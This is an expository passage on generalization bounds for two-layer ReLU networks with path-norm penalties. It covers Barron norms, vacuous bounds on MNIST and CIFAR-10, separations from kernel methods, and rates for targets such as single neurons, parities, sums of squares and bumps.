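MNIST has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels, so ln(2d) is 7.36 and λ_n is about 0.063. The term 8λγ̂ is then 0.50 when γ(f\*) ≤ 1, and larger otherwise. Since the loss cannot exceed 0.5, the bound is vacuous at this sample size for every target, including a constant. A wider network would not help, because the approximation term is only 0.0003 with 10,000 hidden units and γ = 1.

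Some of this is slack in the proof. We can choose the reference network to approximate f\* at the training inputs, so that its empirical risk is at most γ²/(2m) for any sample, and we can give it path norm γ. The chain of inequalities then ends in

γ²/(2m) + λ(γ + 1) + a confidence term.

For γ = 1 the middle term is 0.125, a quarter of its old value. This is still too large to be useful, because a network that outputs 1/2 for every input has a loss of at most 0.125. The table leaves out the confidence term, which is about 0.01 here.

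| γ(f\*) | λ_n(γ + 1) at n = 60,000 | Samples needed for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 9.4 million |
| 10 | 0.69 | 280 million |
| 100 (the cosine target) | 6.3 | 24 billion |

So the theorem shows how the error bound depends on the target, the sample size and the width, but it gives no useful guarantee for any particular network trained on a data set of ordinary size. Many targets of norm 1 are probably easy to learn from 60,000 samples, but the bound doesn't explain why.

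### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

E and colleagues trained two-layer networks of width 10,000 with and without the penalty. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, and kept only the first two classes of CIFAR-10, which leaves 10,000 training images. They trained for 10,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent, and reported means over five runs.

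| Data | n | Penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Path norm / √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | none | 100% | 84.5% | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | yes | 87.4% | 86.9% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | none | 100% | 70.5% | 507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | yes | 91.0% | 72.0% | 0.43 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | none | 100% | 98.8% | 58 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | yes | 98.1% | 97.8% | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 100 | none | 100% | 78.7% | 162 |
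| MNIST | 100 | yes | 100% | 74.9% | 0.41 |

The penalty lowered the path norm by a factor of 200 to 1,200. In another experiment, the path norm grew with the width without the penalty and stayed almost constant with it, as expected from the proof. The penalized networks were also less sensitive to the scale of the initial weights.

The last column omits a factor of 4√(2 ln(2d)) from the a posteriori bound on the gap. This factor is about 15 for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10. Including it gives the penalized networks bounds of about 4.1 and 2.3 on their full training sets. These are far smaller than the bounds for the unpenalized networks, but they are still vacuous because the loss never exceeds 0.5.

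Test accuracy differs by less than four points within each pair of runs, and is higher with the penalty in two pairs and lower in two. A quantity that can change by a factor of several hundred while test accuracy barely changes isn't what determines test accuracy in these runs. The unpenalized networks generalize for some reason that the theorem doesn't cover. E and colleagues call the reliance on an explicit penalty the most unsatisfactory aspect of their result.

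The experiments also measure the path norm of the trained network, not γ(f\*). The proof shows that a penalized minimizer in a wide network has path norm at most about γ(f\*), so a large measured value would imply that the target's norm is large. A small value would imply nothing about γ(f\*), since a network can fit a finite sample without resembling the target elsewhere.

The penalty level in the experiments was 0.1λ_n, a tenth of what the theorem requires. E and colleagues remark only that the requirement isn't necessarily optimal. Without noise, their argument does survive the change. If λ = tλ_n with t below 1, then the empirical risk plus λ_n(path norm + 1) is at most J/t, and the bound becomes

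γ²/(2tm) + λ_n(γ + 1) + a confidence term.

The smaller penalty only magnifies the approximation error, which is tiny at width 10,000. It doesn't make the bound any smaller either.

Another discrepancy is harder to explain. On the full MNIST set, the penalized network has a path norm of 0.27 × √60,000, or about 66. At λ = 0.0063 the penalty alone contributes 0.41 to J. A network with all weights zero has a lower J, because its empirical risk is about 0.245 (about half the labels are 1) and its penalty is almost zero. With 100 training images the mismatch is larger, 0.63 against about 0.25 plus the fixed penalty that both networks incur. Either Adam stopped far from the minimum or the experiments scaled the penalty differently from the formula. Either way, the networks in the table are not the minimizers that the theorem describes.

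### Noisy labels

Noise makes the loss unbounded, but the Rademacher theorem requires a bounded loss. E and colleagues assume that large noise values are as rare as under a normal distribution. They cap the loss at B²/2, with B growing like ln n, which changes the population risk by an amount of order 1/√n. The capped loss changes at most B times as fast as the prediction, and they multiply the penalty by B. The final bound has the same form as before, with a few extra factors of ln n.

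With noisy labels, the reference network has an empirical risk of about half the noise variance, however well it approximates f\*. The bound on the trained path norm contains this risk divided by λ, so it grows like √n and the target's norm no longer controls it. The bound on the population risk still holds because the noise term is irreducible and we subtract it at the end. This works only if λ ≥ λ_n. With a penalty of 0.1λ_n and a noise variance of 0.25, the argument for small penalties multiplies the noise term by 10, so its bound on the excess risk is more than 1. The theorem leaves open the case where the network fits the data more closely than the noise level allows.

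### Classification

In a two-class problem with labels 0 and 1, f\*(x) is the probability that the label is 1. The best classifier predicts 1 when f\*(x) ≥ 1/2, and the trained one applies the same threshold to f̂. The extra classification error is at most 2 × mean of |f̂ − f\*|, by a textbook inequality. The mean of an absolute value is at most the root of the mean square, so the extra error is at most

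2 √(mean of (f̂ − f\*)²).

The printed version, inequality 4.9 in E and colleagues, lacks the square root and is false. If f̂ is off by 0.1 everywhere, it gives 0.02 instead of 0.2. Their corollary has the correct rate, so this is only a misprint. Taking the root slows the rate from n^(−1/2) to n^(−1/4). With d = 784 and γ = 1, even the tightened bound needs about six trillion samples to guarantee an extra error of at most one percentage point.

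When the two classes lie a positive distance apart, one can avoid the root. Suppose the classes are relabeled y = +1 and y = −1, and some function h with Barron norm Q satisfies y h(x) ≥ 1 for every input x. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is at least 1 on every misclassified input, so its expected value bounds the error rate directly. E and Wojtowytsch carry out the a priori analysis in this setting, with Q in place of γ(f\*). The estimation error is again of order Q√(ln(d)/n), and for Q = 1 about nine million samples would be enough to reduce it to one percentage point.

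The bound depends on the difficulty of the problem through Q. If a gap of width δ along one coordinate separates the classes, two hinges with total path norm 4/δ are enough. For any two classes a distance δ > 0 apart, E and Wojtowytsch prove that a separating function with finite norm exists, and their bound on Q grows like (1/δ)^d. (Their proof bounds the Barron norm by the first Fourier moment. This step fails for the cosine target, which has a moment of 5 and a norm of about 100. Using the second moment changes the power of 1/δ, but the bound is still exponential in d.) Some problems do need a norm exponential in d. On the grid of points whose coordinates are −1, 0 or 1, they show by a Rademacher argument that at least one labelling needs a norm of order 3^(d/2), up to a logarithmic factor. For d = 20 this is already above 10,000.

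### The smallest path norm that fits the data

One can also drop the penalty and ask for the network with the smallest path norm among those that fit every label exactly. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that without label noise its population risk is at most of order

(γ(f\*)² + 1) √(ln(2d)/n),

again leaving out the confidence term. The norm appears squared because they don't clip the output, so the loss can change faster when the network's values are large.

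The proof needs a network that fits the training data exactly and has a small path norm, and it builds this network from two others. The sampled network has path norm at most 2γ and leaves small errors at the training points. A second network, with random input weights, corrects those errors and adds at most γ to the path norm. The correction works only if the random units can produce any n values at the n training points. This depends on μ, the smallest eigenvalue of an n × n matrix that records how similarly random units respond to each pair of training inputs. The theorem requires a width of at least 8n² ln(2n²)/μ². Since μ is at most 1, the required width for 60,000 images is at least 650 billion hidden units.

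A short geometric argument does much better. Each unit's outputs on the n training inputs form a point in n-dimensional space, and the vector of labels is γ(f\*) times a weighted average of such points and their negatives. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of any number of points in n dimensions is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. So some network with n + 1 hidden units fits all the labels with path norm at most γ(f\*), and no eigenvalue is involved. For MNIST that is 60,001 units. The same network can serve as the reference network in the penalized theorem, so the theorem's approximation term vanishes once the width exceeds the sample size.

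Fitting noisy labels exactly requires a path norm that grows roughly like √n, as the lower bound for random labels shows, so the bound on the risk stops shrinking as n grows. E and colleagues expect their result to get worse with noise, though they point to work on kernel regression in which noise does less harm in high dimension.

Xu and colleagues instead study the network that fits the data while staying closest to its initial weights. They bound its risk in terms of the target's second Fourier moment, with a leading term proportional to d. The constant is at least 5 even without the contribution from the target's norm, and at n = 60,000 and d = 784 the leading term alone exceeds 2,400.

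### Sharper rates for the same targets

The n^(−1/2) rate can be improved slightly by measuring the size of the class of targets more precisely. The metric entropy of a class at scale ε is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to come within ε of every member. For many classes, the best achievable squared error is ε², where ε is the scale at which the entropy equals nε². If the entropy grows like ε^(−2), this gives ε² = n^(−1/2). For targets with Barron norm at most 1, Siegel and Xu showed that the exact growth is only ε^(−2d/(d+3)), which gives ε² = n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

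Parhi and Nowak prove that this is the minimax rate up to logarithms, under Gaussian noise, and that a two-layer ReLU network trained with weight decay reaches it. Weight decay is the standard penalty on the sum of squared weights. Among the rescalings of a unit's weights that leave its output unchanged, the minimizer uses the one with the smallest penalty. The smallest value of (a² + ‖w‖₂²)/2 is |a| ‖w‖₂, reached when |a| = ‖w‖₂. For example, the penalty on the unit 2σ(x₁ − x₂) is 3 as written and 2.83 after rescaling. Training a two-layer network to the global minimum with weight decay is therefore equivalent to training with a path-norm penalty that uses ‖w‖₂ in place of ‖w‖₁. The theory is thus much closer to practice than the 2018 objective suggests, at least when training uses weight decay and finds the global minimum.

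The minimax rate, like the optimal entropy bound, hides a constant whose dependence on d is unclear. Liu, Dadi and Cevher object that if this constant grows exponentially in d, the rate does not avoid the curse of dimensionality. They prove an entropy bound of 6144 d⁵ ε^(−2d/(d+2)) for d above 5, in which the constant is explicit. They use it to derive a slightly slower rate that allows noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

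| Dimension d | E, Ma and Wu | Liu, Dadi and Cevher | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.565 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| 784 | 0.5 | 0.5006 | 0.5010 |

The improvement is mostly theoretical. The estimation term in the bound of Liu, Dadi and Cevher has a factor of d². If we set the remaining constants in both bounds to 1, this term falls below √(ln(2d)/n) in ten dimensions only when n exceeds about 10^39. In higher dimensions the required n is even larger, because d² grows and the exponents of n in the two bounds are almost equal.

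Liu, Dadi and Cevher also address how to find the minimizer, which the other theorems take as given. The penalized problem is not convex in the weights, and optimization over Barron functions is NP-hard in general. But once the width exceeds n + 1, the penalized problem has the same minimum as a convex problem, and solving the convex problem gives a global minimizer. The convex problem has one block of variables for each way a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into active and inactive ones. The number of blocks grows like (n/r)^r, where r is the rank of the data matrix, so this works only for small or low-rank data. On a breast cancer data set with 30 features and up to 300 training points, the test error was clearly lower than that of a kernel method, but they describe the algorithm as inefficient and unstable.

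The approach also extends to targets with an infinite Barron norm. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU$^k$ neural networks*, approximate these less smooth targets by functions of finite norm and let the norm grow as the approximation improves. By balancing that growth against the estimation error, they show that two-layer networks reach the minimax rate for ordinary smoothness classes, and that networks with more parameters than samples nearly reach it. These rates are slow in high dimension, which is unavoidable for such large classes.

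Smaller classes allow faster rates. For targets with a bounded second Fourier moment, the minimax exponent of Ma and Yang is 0.583 in ten dimensions, compared with 0.565 for the Barron norm. The gain is small because that class is still very rich. All these rates are for the hardest target with a given norm. A single hidden unit also has norm 1, but it is far from the hardest target.

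## One neuron as the target: networks against kernel methods

Kernel methods and networks with a path-norm penalty have almost the same error bound, but each bound uses a different norm of the target function. The two norms differ most when the target is a single hidden unit.

A kernel method starts from a function K(x, x') that measures how similar two inputs are. Its prediction is α_1 K(x, x_1) + … + α_n K(x, x_n), and training sets only the coefficients α_i. Kernel ridge regression picks the coefficients that minimize the squared error plus a penalty on the kernel norm of the prediction.

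Every distribution π of input weights defines a kernel, the mean of σ(w·x)σ(w·x') over w drawn from π. Regression with this kernel is equivalent to training only the output weights a(w) of an infinitely wide network, with the input weights frozen. The kernel norm of a function is the smallest root-mean-square value of a(w) among the output weights that produce it. For targets with a finite kernel norm, E and colleagues cite a risk of order (kernel norm)/√n, the same rate in n as for the penalized network.

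### Two norms of one function

Let f\*(x) = σ(w\*·x) with ‖w\*‖₁ = 1 and inputs in [−1, 1]^d. The Barron norm of f\* is at most 1, because f\* is one unit with output weight 1. Every unit with ‖w‖₁ = 1 outputs at most 1 on the cube, so no function exceeds its Barron norm there. Since f\* equals 1 at the corner where each coordinate has the sign of the matching entry of w\*, its Barron norm is also at least 1.

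For the kernel norm, let π be uniform over all w with ‖w‖₁ = 1. We can approximate f\* with frozen units by giving the same output weight to all units with w close to w\* and zero to the rest. If the chosen units have probability p, that weight must be about 1/p. The mean of |a(w)| stays at 1, but the root mean square is 1/√p, which is 1,000 for p = 10^(−6). A closer approximation needs a smaller p, so the norm grows without limit.

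No other choice of a(w) works either. When x moves slightly, only the units whose hinges it crosses change the slope of the average of a(w)σ(w·x). At any x other than the origin, the units with a hinge exactly at x have probability zero, so the slope is continuous there. The slope of f\* jumps across the hyperplane w\*·x = 0, which contains points other than the origin when d is at least 2. So no a(w) with a finite mean represents f\*, and the kernel norm of f\* is infinite.

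The gap also appears for smoother targets. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) studies inputs on the unit sphere and measures w by its Euclidean length. With 99 inputs and a constant coordinate, a linear function v·x with v of unit length has Barron norm at most 2 and kernel norm 20. With 100 inputs and a constant, 52 bounded derivatives guarantee a finite kernel norm, but the kernel norm of |w·x|^51, which has 50 continuous derivatives, is infinite. If a function depends only on one projection w·x, two bounded derivatives are enough to make its Barron norm finite, and that norm does not grow with the input dimension d.

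### A union of kernel spaces

The Barron norm is the smallest kernel norm over all distributions π, so the Barron space is the union of the kernel spaces. For f\*, the best π puts all its probability on w\*. The kernel is then σ(w\*·x)σ(w\*·x'), and its space contains only the multiples of f\*. One noiseless example with w\*·x > 0 is enough to learn f\* with this kernel, but choosing the kernel requires knowing w\*.

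*Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains* (2025) describes the same idea as choosing a kernel from an infinite set and then choosing a function from that kernel's space. E and colleagues interpret the two-layer network as a kernel method that adapts its kernel to the data, where the input weights determine the kernel and the output weights determine the function.

The union is not a kernel space, because every kernel norm satisfies the parallelogram law, ‖g + h‖² + ‖g − h‖² = 2‖g‖² + 2‖h‖², and the Barron norm does not. For example, g = σ(x₁) and h = σ(x₂) each have Barron norm 1, while g + h and g − h each have Barron norm 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4.

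Searching over all kernels increases the bound surprisingly little. For one fixed π, functions with kernel norm at most Q have Rademacher complexity at most Q/√n. Allowing every π at once gives the same bound as for networks of path norm Q, which is about eight times larger when d = 1,000. This comparison concerns only complexity and assumes that training can carry out the search.

### The fitted exponents

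E and colleagues compared the two methods numerically on the one-neuron target, using the uniform distribution for the kernel. They assumed that the population risk shrinks like n^(−β) and estimated β. The last two columns give the factor, calculated from β, by which the sample must grow to reduce the error tenfold.

| Dimension d | β, network | β, kernel | Sample growth, network | Sample growth, kernel |
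|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 7 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 720 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 10 | 14 million |

The paper gives no sample sizes, widths or error bars for this experiment, so differences in the second decimal place mean little. The gap between the methods is much larger than that, and it widens with d, as expected from the norms.

The network's exponents are about twice the 1/2 in the theorem. The theorem allows this because its rate has to hold for the hardest target of a given Barron norm, and a single neuron is a very easy one. With exact labels, each input with a nonzero label gives a linear equation w\*·x = y, and d independent equations determine w\*. If half the inputs activate the neuron, about 2d samples are enough to find w\* for a learner that knows the target is one neuron.

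The penalty probably explains why the exponent is close to 1. Suppose the fitted network is aσ(w\*·x), a shrunken copy of f\*, and let s be the mean square of f\*. Minimizing (1 − a)²s/2 + λa gives 1 − a = λ/s, so the squared error is λ²/s. Since the theorem's λ is proportional to 1/√n, this error is proportional to 1/n.

The bound is still very loose here. For d = 784, about 1,600 exact labels determine the neuron, but the bound requires 9.4 million samples for a risk of 0.01.

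### Lower bounds for functions fixed in advance

An infinite kernel norm makes the kernel bound useless, but it doesn't prove that kernel regression does badly. Functions of finite kernel norm can come arbitrarily close to f\*, so the error may still go to zero quickly. Ruling this out takes a lower bound on the error.

The usual starting point is that a kernel method's prediction is a linear combination of the n functions K(x, x_i), which do not depend on the labels. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short proof that this severely restricts the method. Take N possible targets that are orthonormal, meaning that each has mean square 1 and the product of any two averages to zero. Let W be the set of all linear combinations of n fixed functions. For any one direction in W, the squared lengths of the N targets' projections onto it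 sum to at most 1, so their projections onto W have squared lengths that sum to at most n. The squared error, averaged over the N targets, is therefore at least 1 − n/N. This holds even if the method chooses its inputs deliberately, as long as it chooses them all before seeing any labels.

Hsu applies this to parities. The parity of k bits, each +1 or −1, is their product. There are N = (d choose k) such functions on d bits, and they are orthonormal under uniform inputs. The product depends only on the sum of the k bits and alternates in sign as the sum steps through its k + 1 possible values, so a zigzag function built from hinges along one direction reproduces it. Adding up the slope changes gives a Barron norm of at most 2k² when the labels are 0 and 1. The table compares the kernel lower bound with the tightened bound for a wide penalized network, with k = 10 and a target risk of 0.01.

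| Bits d | Samples any kernel method needs, at least | Samples that suffice for the penalized network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 6.9 × 10^10 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^10 |

Both numbers are impractical, but the comparison is proved. At d = 1,000 the two columns differ by a factor of over 10^12, and the network's requirement grows only with ln d.

Barron used the same kind of argument in 1993 with waves in place of parities. There are exponentially many orthonormal waves of the same frequency, and any wave missing from the fixed set is a target that the set approximates badly. This gives his lower bound of (1/m)^(2/d) on the squared error with m fixed functions. *How Powerful are Shallow Neural Networks with Bandlimited Random Weights?* (2020) points out that the root-mean-square version of this bound has a factor C/d in front, so for a fixed Fourier-moment norm C it goes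 to zero as d grows. The bound therefore shows that reducing the error further takes extremely many functions in high dimension, but not that the error is large to begin with.

*A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks and linear methods* (2021) gives a sharper calculation for single neurons. It defines the separation by comparing the worst-case error of networks over a class of neurons with that of the best possible fixed features. The comparison needs a whole class because we could include any one known neuron among the features.

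Bach's formulas give the size of the separation. On the sphere, the counterparts of Fourier waves are the spherical harmonics, polynomials sorted by a degree k that acts as a frequency. With d inputs and a constant, there are on the order of k^(d−1) independent harmonics of degree k, and the degree-k part of a ReLU unit has a mean square that is either zero or of order k^(−4). Averaged over all directions w\*, the r fixed functions that best approximate the unit are the harmonics of lowest degree. They reach degree K of about r^(1/d), and the remaining squared error is of order K^(−3), or r^(−3/d). The kernel norm needed to match f\* up to degree K grows as K^(d/2), so with 100 inputs, halving the root-mean-square error multiplies the norm by about 10 billion.

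Kernel methods can still learn a neuron approximately. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) considers kernels that don't change when both inputs rotate together, with inputs scaled so that w\*·x is approximately standard normal. When n is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), the test error stays near the mean square of the part of σ that polynomials of degree ℓ cannot capture, whichever of these kernels is used. For the ReLU, whose mean square is 0.5 in this setting, the remaining error is as follows.

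| Sample size n | Test error of the best such kernel |
|---|---|
| between d and d² | 0.091 |
| between d² and d⁴ | 0.011 |
| between d⁴ and d⁶ | 0.005 |

With d = 100, going from about ten thousand samples to a hundred million barely reduces the error below 0.011, which is 2% of the mean square. Whether a kernel method "fails" on a neuron therefore depends on the accuracy required. The kernel's fitted β also depends on the range of sample sizes, because the error in the table falls in steps, not as a power of n. The β of 0.14 at d = 1,000 may come from a single flat stretch.

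Liu, Dadi and Cevher use covering numbers to state the separation. Their entropy bound has a factor d⁵, which a later version of the paper reduces to d. A class with entropy of order ε^(−2d/(d+2)) takes roughly entropy/ε² samples to learn to root-mean-square error ε. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 4,600 samples, ignoring constants and the factor d. They compare this with a requirement of order ε^(−d) for kernel methods to approximate one neuron, quoted from earlier work, which would mean 10 billion samples. The harmonics calculation above supports only ε^(−2d/3), or about 4.6 million. Even with this smaller figure, the separation grows exponentially with d.

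### Finding the neuron

All these comparisons assume that the network is a global minimizer of the penalized objective. Bach builds the network one unit at a time, but finding the best next ReLU unit is NP-hard in general, even to within a constant factor. Drawing many random units, freezing them and penalizing the sum of their absolute output weights avoids this search. The result converges to the Barron-norm solution as the number of units grows, but this generally takes exponentially many units because one of them has to be close to w\*.

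Finding the weights of a single neuron can be easy. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* cites a proof that gradient descent on one unit, σ(w·x), reaches an error of order (d log d)/n once n exceeds a constant times d log d, under technical conditions on σ. The model in that proof already has the form of the target, so the result does not cover wide networks, where training would have to find that one unit is enough. Hsu notes that researchers know of no efficient algorithm for learning parities from randomly drawn examples with noisy labels, and conjecture that none exists, so a target can have a small Barron norm and still have no known efficient method for learning it from such data. E and colleagues concede that in the very wide networks where gradient descent is best understood, it does no better than the kernel method defined by the initial weights. In that regime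 the relevant norm of f\* is the kernel norm, which is infinite.

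## Targets whose norm is small, large or infinite

The bounds for penalized networks help only if the target has a small norm. A single hidden unit has norm 1, but for other targets someone has to work the norm out, and for some simple formulas it is infinite. To compare targets, we can take the tightened bound for a very wide network. Without its confidence term, it guarantees a risk of ρ once the sample size reaches

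n = 32 ln(2d) (γ + 1)² / ρ²,

so the requirement grows with the square of the norm.

### The sum of squares

Let f\*(x) = (x_1² + … + x_d²)/d, with inputs uniform on [−1, 1]^d. In one dimension, x² is a sum of hinges with kinks spread evenly over [−1, 1] and a total slope change of 2 per unit of length. Its norm, computed as for the cosine target, is the integral of 2(1 + |t|) from −1 to 1, which is 6. The norm of f\* is also 6. It is at most 6 because f\* is an average of d such functions, and at least 6 because f\* equals t² on the diagonal, where every coordinate equals t.

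The norm is therefore only 6 in every dimension, yet for d = 60 the bound guarantees a risk of 0.01 only with about 75 million samples. A network that outputs 1/3 for every input has a risk of just 0.0007, because an average of 60 independent squares is nearly always close to 1/3. The bound doesn't fall below 0.0007 until there are about 14 billion samples.

In many scientific problems the quantity of interest is the sum, not the average, so Zhang, Zepeda-Núñez and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the mapping x ↦ ∑_{i=1}^d x_i^2*, ask how many samples it takes to learn the sum to a fixed squared error ε. Dividing the sum by d divides the squared error by d², so the average f\* has to be learned to squared error ε/d². The bound guarantees this with a sample size of order d⁴/ε².

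They tested this on dense networks with two hidden layers of 50d ReLU units each, for d between 4 and 60. They measured the exponent with which the test loss for the sum grows with d at a fixed number of samples n, and the exponent with which it falls with n at a fixed d. The first exponent divided by the second gives the power of d at which n must grow to keep the loss constant.

| Dense network | Test loss against d | Test loss against n | Samples needed |
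|---|---|---|---|
| The bound, without logarithms | d² | n^(−0.5) | d⁴ |
| No penalty, early stopping | d^3.6 | n^(−0.8) | d^4.5 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | d^2.5 | n^(−1.0) | d^2.5 |
| Path-norm penalty | d^2.1 | not measured | |

The abstract gives d² for the penalized networks, but the main text gives d^2.5. The last column is a rough estimate because it assumes that the loss is a power of d times a power of n, and because the experimenters chose the penalty levels using the test loss. Without a penalty, the agreement with d⁴ is mostly coincidence, because the loss grows much faster with d, and falls faster with n, than the bound does.

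The path norms are better evidence. Since the target's norm is the same in every dimension, the theorem implies that the path norm of a penalized network should not grow with d. In the experiment it shrank slightly, like d^(−0.16), while without a penalty it grew like d^1.1. This is one of the few experiments in which the target's norm is known, and the theorem's prediction held for the penalized network even though that network has one more hidden layer than the theorem covers.

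The largest effect in the paper comes from the network's architecture, not the target's norm. Zhang and colleagues also trained a local network, which applies one small network to each coordinate and averages the outputs. With the same 100,000 samples, it had almost no generalization gap, and its test loss was orders of magnitude lower than the dense network's. It has this advantage because its architecture already encodes that the target is a sum over coordinates. The dense network can represent the same function by setting the extra weights to zero. In a run with d = 20, they copied the weights of a trained local network into a dense one and resumed training. The training loss fell below that of the local network, but the gap between training and test loss stayed noticeably larger. Training therefore moved the dense network from a very good starting point towards functions that fit the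 sample better but the target worse.

### The parity of k bits

Parities, the products of k out of d bits from the comparison with kernel methods, also have a norm that one can estimate by hand. If S is the sum of the k bits, then (k − S)/2 of them equal −1, so their product is

cos(π(k − S)/2).

This is a single wave. Its frequency vector has entries of π/2 (up to sign) for the k bits and 0 elsewhere, so the absolute entries sum to πk/2. The second Fourier moment M is the square of this sum, about 2.5k². The inequality γ ≤ 4M + |f(0)| + 2‖∇f(0)‖₁ then bounds the Barron norm by a quantity of order k². For k = 10 the bound is 988, or 493 if the labels are 0 and 1. The zigzag construction gives 200 for the same labels.

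The true norm is not much smaller. Suppose the parity, with labels ±1, is an average of units with output weights ±γ. The parity's average product with itself over all inputs is 1, so some unit's average product with the parity is at least 1/γ in absolute value. With k = 10 and ‖w‖₁ = 1, the unit σ(S/10) has an average product of 14/1024, and a short Fourier argument shows that no unit has a larger one. So γ is at least 73, or 37 for labels 0 and 1. For large k the same argument gives a norm of at least about 2.5k^1.5.

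The sample size in the bound is then of order k⁴ ln d, which is polynomial in k but still tens of billions for k = 10 and d = 100. However, there are about 2^44 ways to choose 10 bits out of 100, and each exact label rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 54 labels are almost always enough to identify the right 10. As with the single neuron, the norm-based bound is valid but greatly overestimates how much data the problem needs.

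The bound also gives no information about computing time. If we write the bits as 0 and 1, each exact label gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination efficiently finds the bits from slightly more than d examples. With noisy labels, the case Hsu points to, nobody knows an efficient algorithm, although the Barron norm is the same.

### Jumps, bumps and creases

The Barron norm limits how fast a function can change. If ‖w‖₁ = 1 and no coordinate of x changes by more than h, then σ(w·x) changes by at most h. An average of such units with output weights ±γ therefore changes by at most γh. A function with a jump exceeds this limit for every γ, so its norm is infinite. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 has a norm of at least 100.

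*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) proves the corresponding fact for a norm that uses Euclidean lengths of w and leaves out constant terms and one linear function. It also gives a formula for that norm in terms of derivatives of the target. Roughly speaking, in odd dimension d, the formula takes the target's integrals over hyperplanes, differentiates them d + 1 times and adds up the results. The paper uses this formula to calculate the norm of a bump that is zero outside a ball.

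In odd dimension d ≥ 3, let f(x) = (1 − |x|²)^k inside the unit ball and 0 outside. Its norm is finite exactly when k is at least (d + 1)/2. In three dimensions k = 2 is enough, and the norm is about 46. In five dimensions k = 2 gives an infinite norm, because the function is not smooth enough at the boundary of the ball. In 101 dimensions k has to be at least 51. With k = (d + 1)/2 + 2 the norm lies between d(d + 5) and 2d(d + 5), or between about 10,700 and 21,400 for d = 101. So a bump can have a finite norm in any dimension, but it has to be smoother as the dimension grows, and its norm gets larger.

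Shrinking a bump from radius 1 to radius ε multiplies its norm by 1/ε. The three-dimensional bump with radius 0.1 has norm 463, and the bound requires about a hundred times as many samples for it as for the bump with radius 1. Ongie and colleagues consider this growth desirable. If narrow spikes had small norms, the function of smallest norm that fits the data could have a spike at every data point and be zero elsewhere.

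Slope and smoothness are not the whole story, because the direction of a crease matters too. Consider the narrow pyramid

f(x) = max(0, 1 − 2|x₁| − 2|x₂|)

on the square [−1, 1]². It is continuous, its slopes are bounded and it has only five flat pieces, yet its norm is infinite. The reason is that each ReLU unit has its crease along an entire line. An edge of the pyramid is a crease along a short segment. To produce it, some units with a positive total weight must have their crease on exactly that line, and these units then bend the function along the rest of the line too. No other units can undo this, since a unit whose crease lies on a different line meets this one in at most a single point.

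Rezaei and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning*, prove in general that if a function of two variables has finite Barron norm and is smooth enough away from its creases, then the creases are entire straight lines. The norm therefore depends on the set of inputs considered. The wider pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) has infinite norm on the plane. Its norm is finite on the square [−1, 1]² because each crease runs from one side of the square to another, and a weighted sum of a few hinges equals the pyramid exactly there.

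Their paper applies this restriction to a thin elastic sheet in the shape of a ring, which can lower its energy by folding along a circle. Two-layer networks can fold the sheet only along straight lines, so even at infinite width their lowest energy stays a fixed amount above that of the circular fold. They also prove that no such gap exists for a large class of simpler energies, because functions with finite Barron norm can approximate any function with bounded slope to any accuracy, both in its values and, on average, in its slopes. The norms of the approximating functions may grow without limit, however.

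### Rates for targets of infinite norm

Yang and Zhou's result implies that a penalized network can still learn a target of infinite norm, such as a function with a jump, but at a slower rate.

Let f\* be 1 where x₁ > 0 and 0 elsewhere, with uniform inputs. We replace the jump by a ramp of width δ, which costs a path norm of 2/δ + 1 and has a risk of δ/48. The bound becomes

δ/48 + λ_n (2/δ + 2).

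A narrower ramp approximates the jump more accurately but has a larger norm. The best width is √(96λ_n), and since λ_n shrinks like n^(−1/2), the bound shrinks like n^(−1/4). In ten dimensions the bound reaches 0.01 at about 400 million samples, roughly a hundred times as many as for a target that is a single hidden unit. The bound depends on the dimension d only through ln(2d), because the jump lies along one flat boundary.

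Without such structure the rates are much worse. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, study targets with bounded derivatives up to order α, where α is a whole number below (d + 3)/2. Most of these targets lie outside the Barron space. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network with a path-norm penalty, and enough hidden units, has a squared error of order

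n^(−2α/(2α + d))

up to a logarithm, and that no method can guarantee a faster rate over this class. Yang and Zhou had proved this rate for a path norm with Euclidean lengths and for bounded or Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues extend it to the penalty with ‖w‖₁ and to other noise with equally light tails.

The rate comes from approximating the target with a smoothed version of it. When α = 1, the target has bounded slope, and smoothing it at scale h changes its values by about h and gives a function whose norm is at most of order h^(−(d+1)/2). A larger n allows a larger norm and therefore a smaller h, and the best choice is h = n^(−1/(d+2)). In ten dimensions with a million samples, h is about 0.32 and the norm about 560. The squared error, h², is then about 0.1, ignoring constants, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10^12 samples. In two dimensions the rate is n^(−1/2), so the infinite norm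 does little harm for a target like the narrow pyramid.

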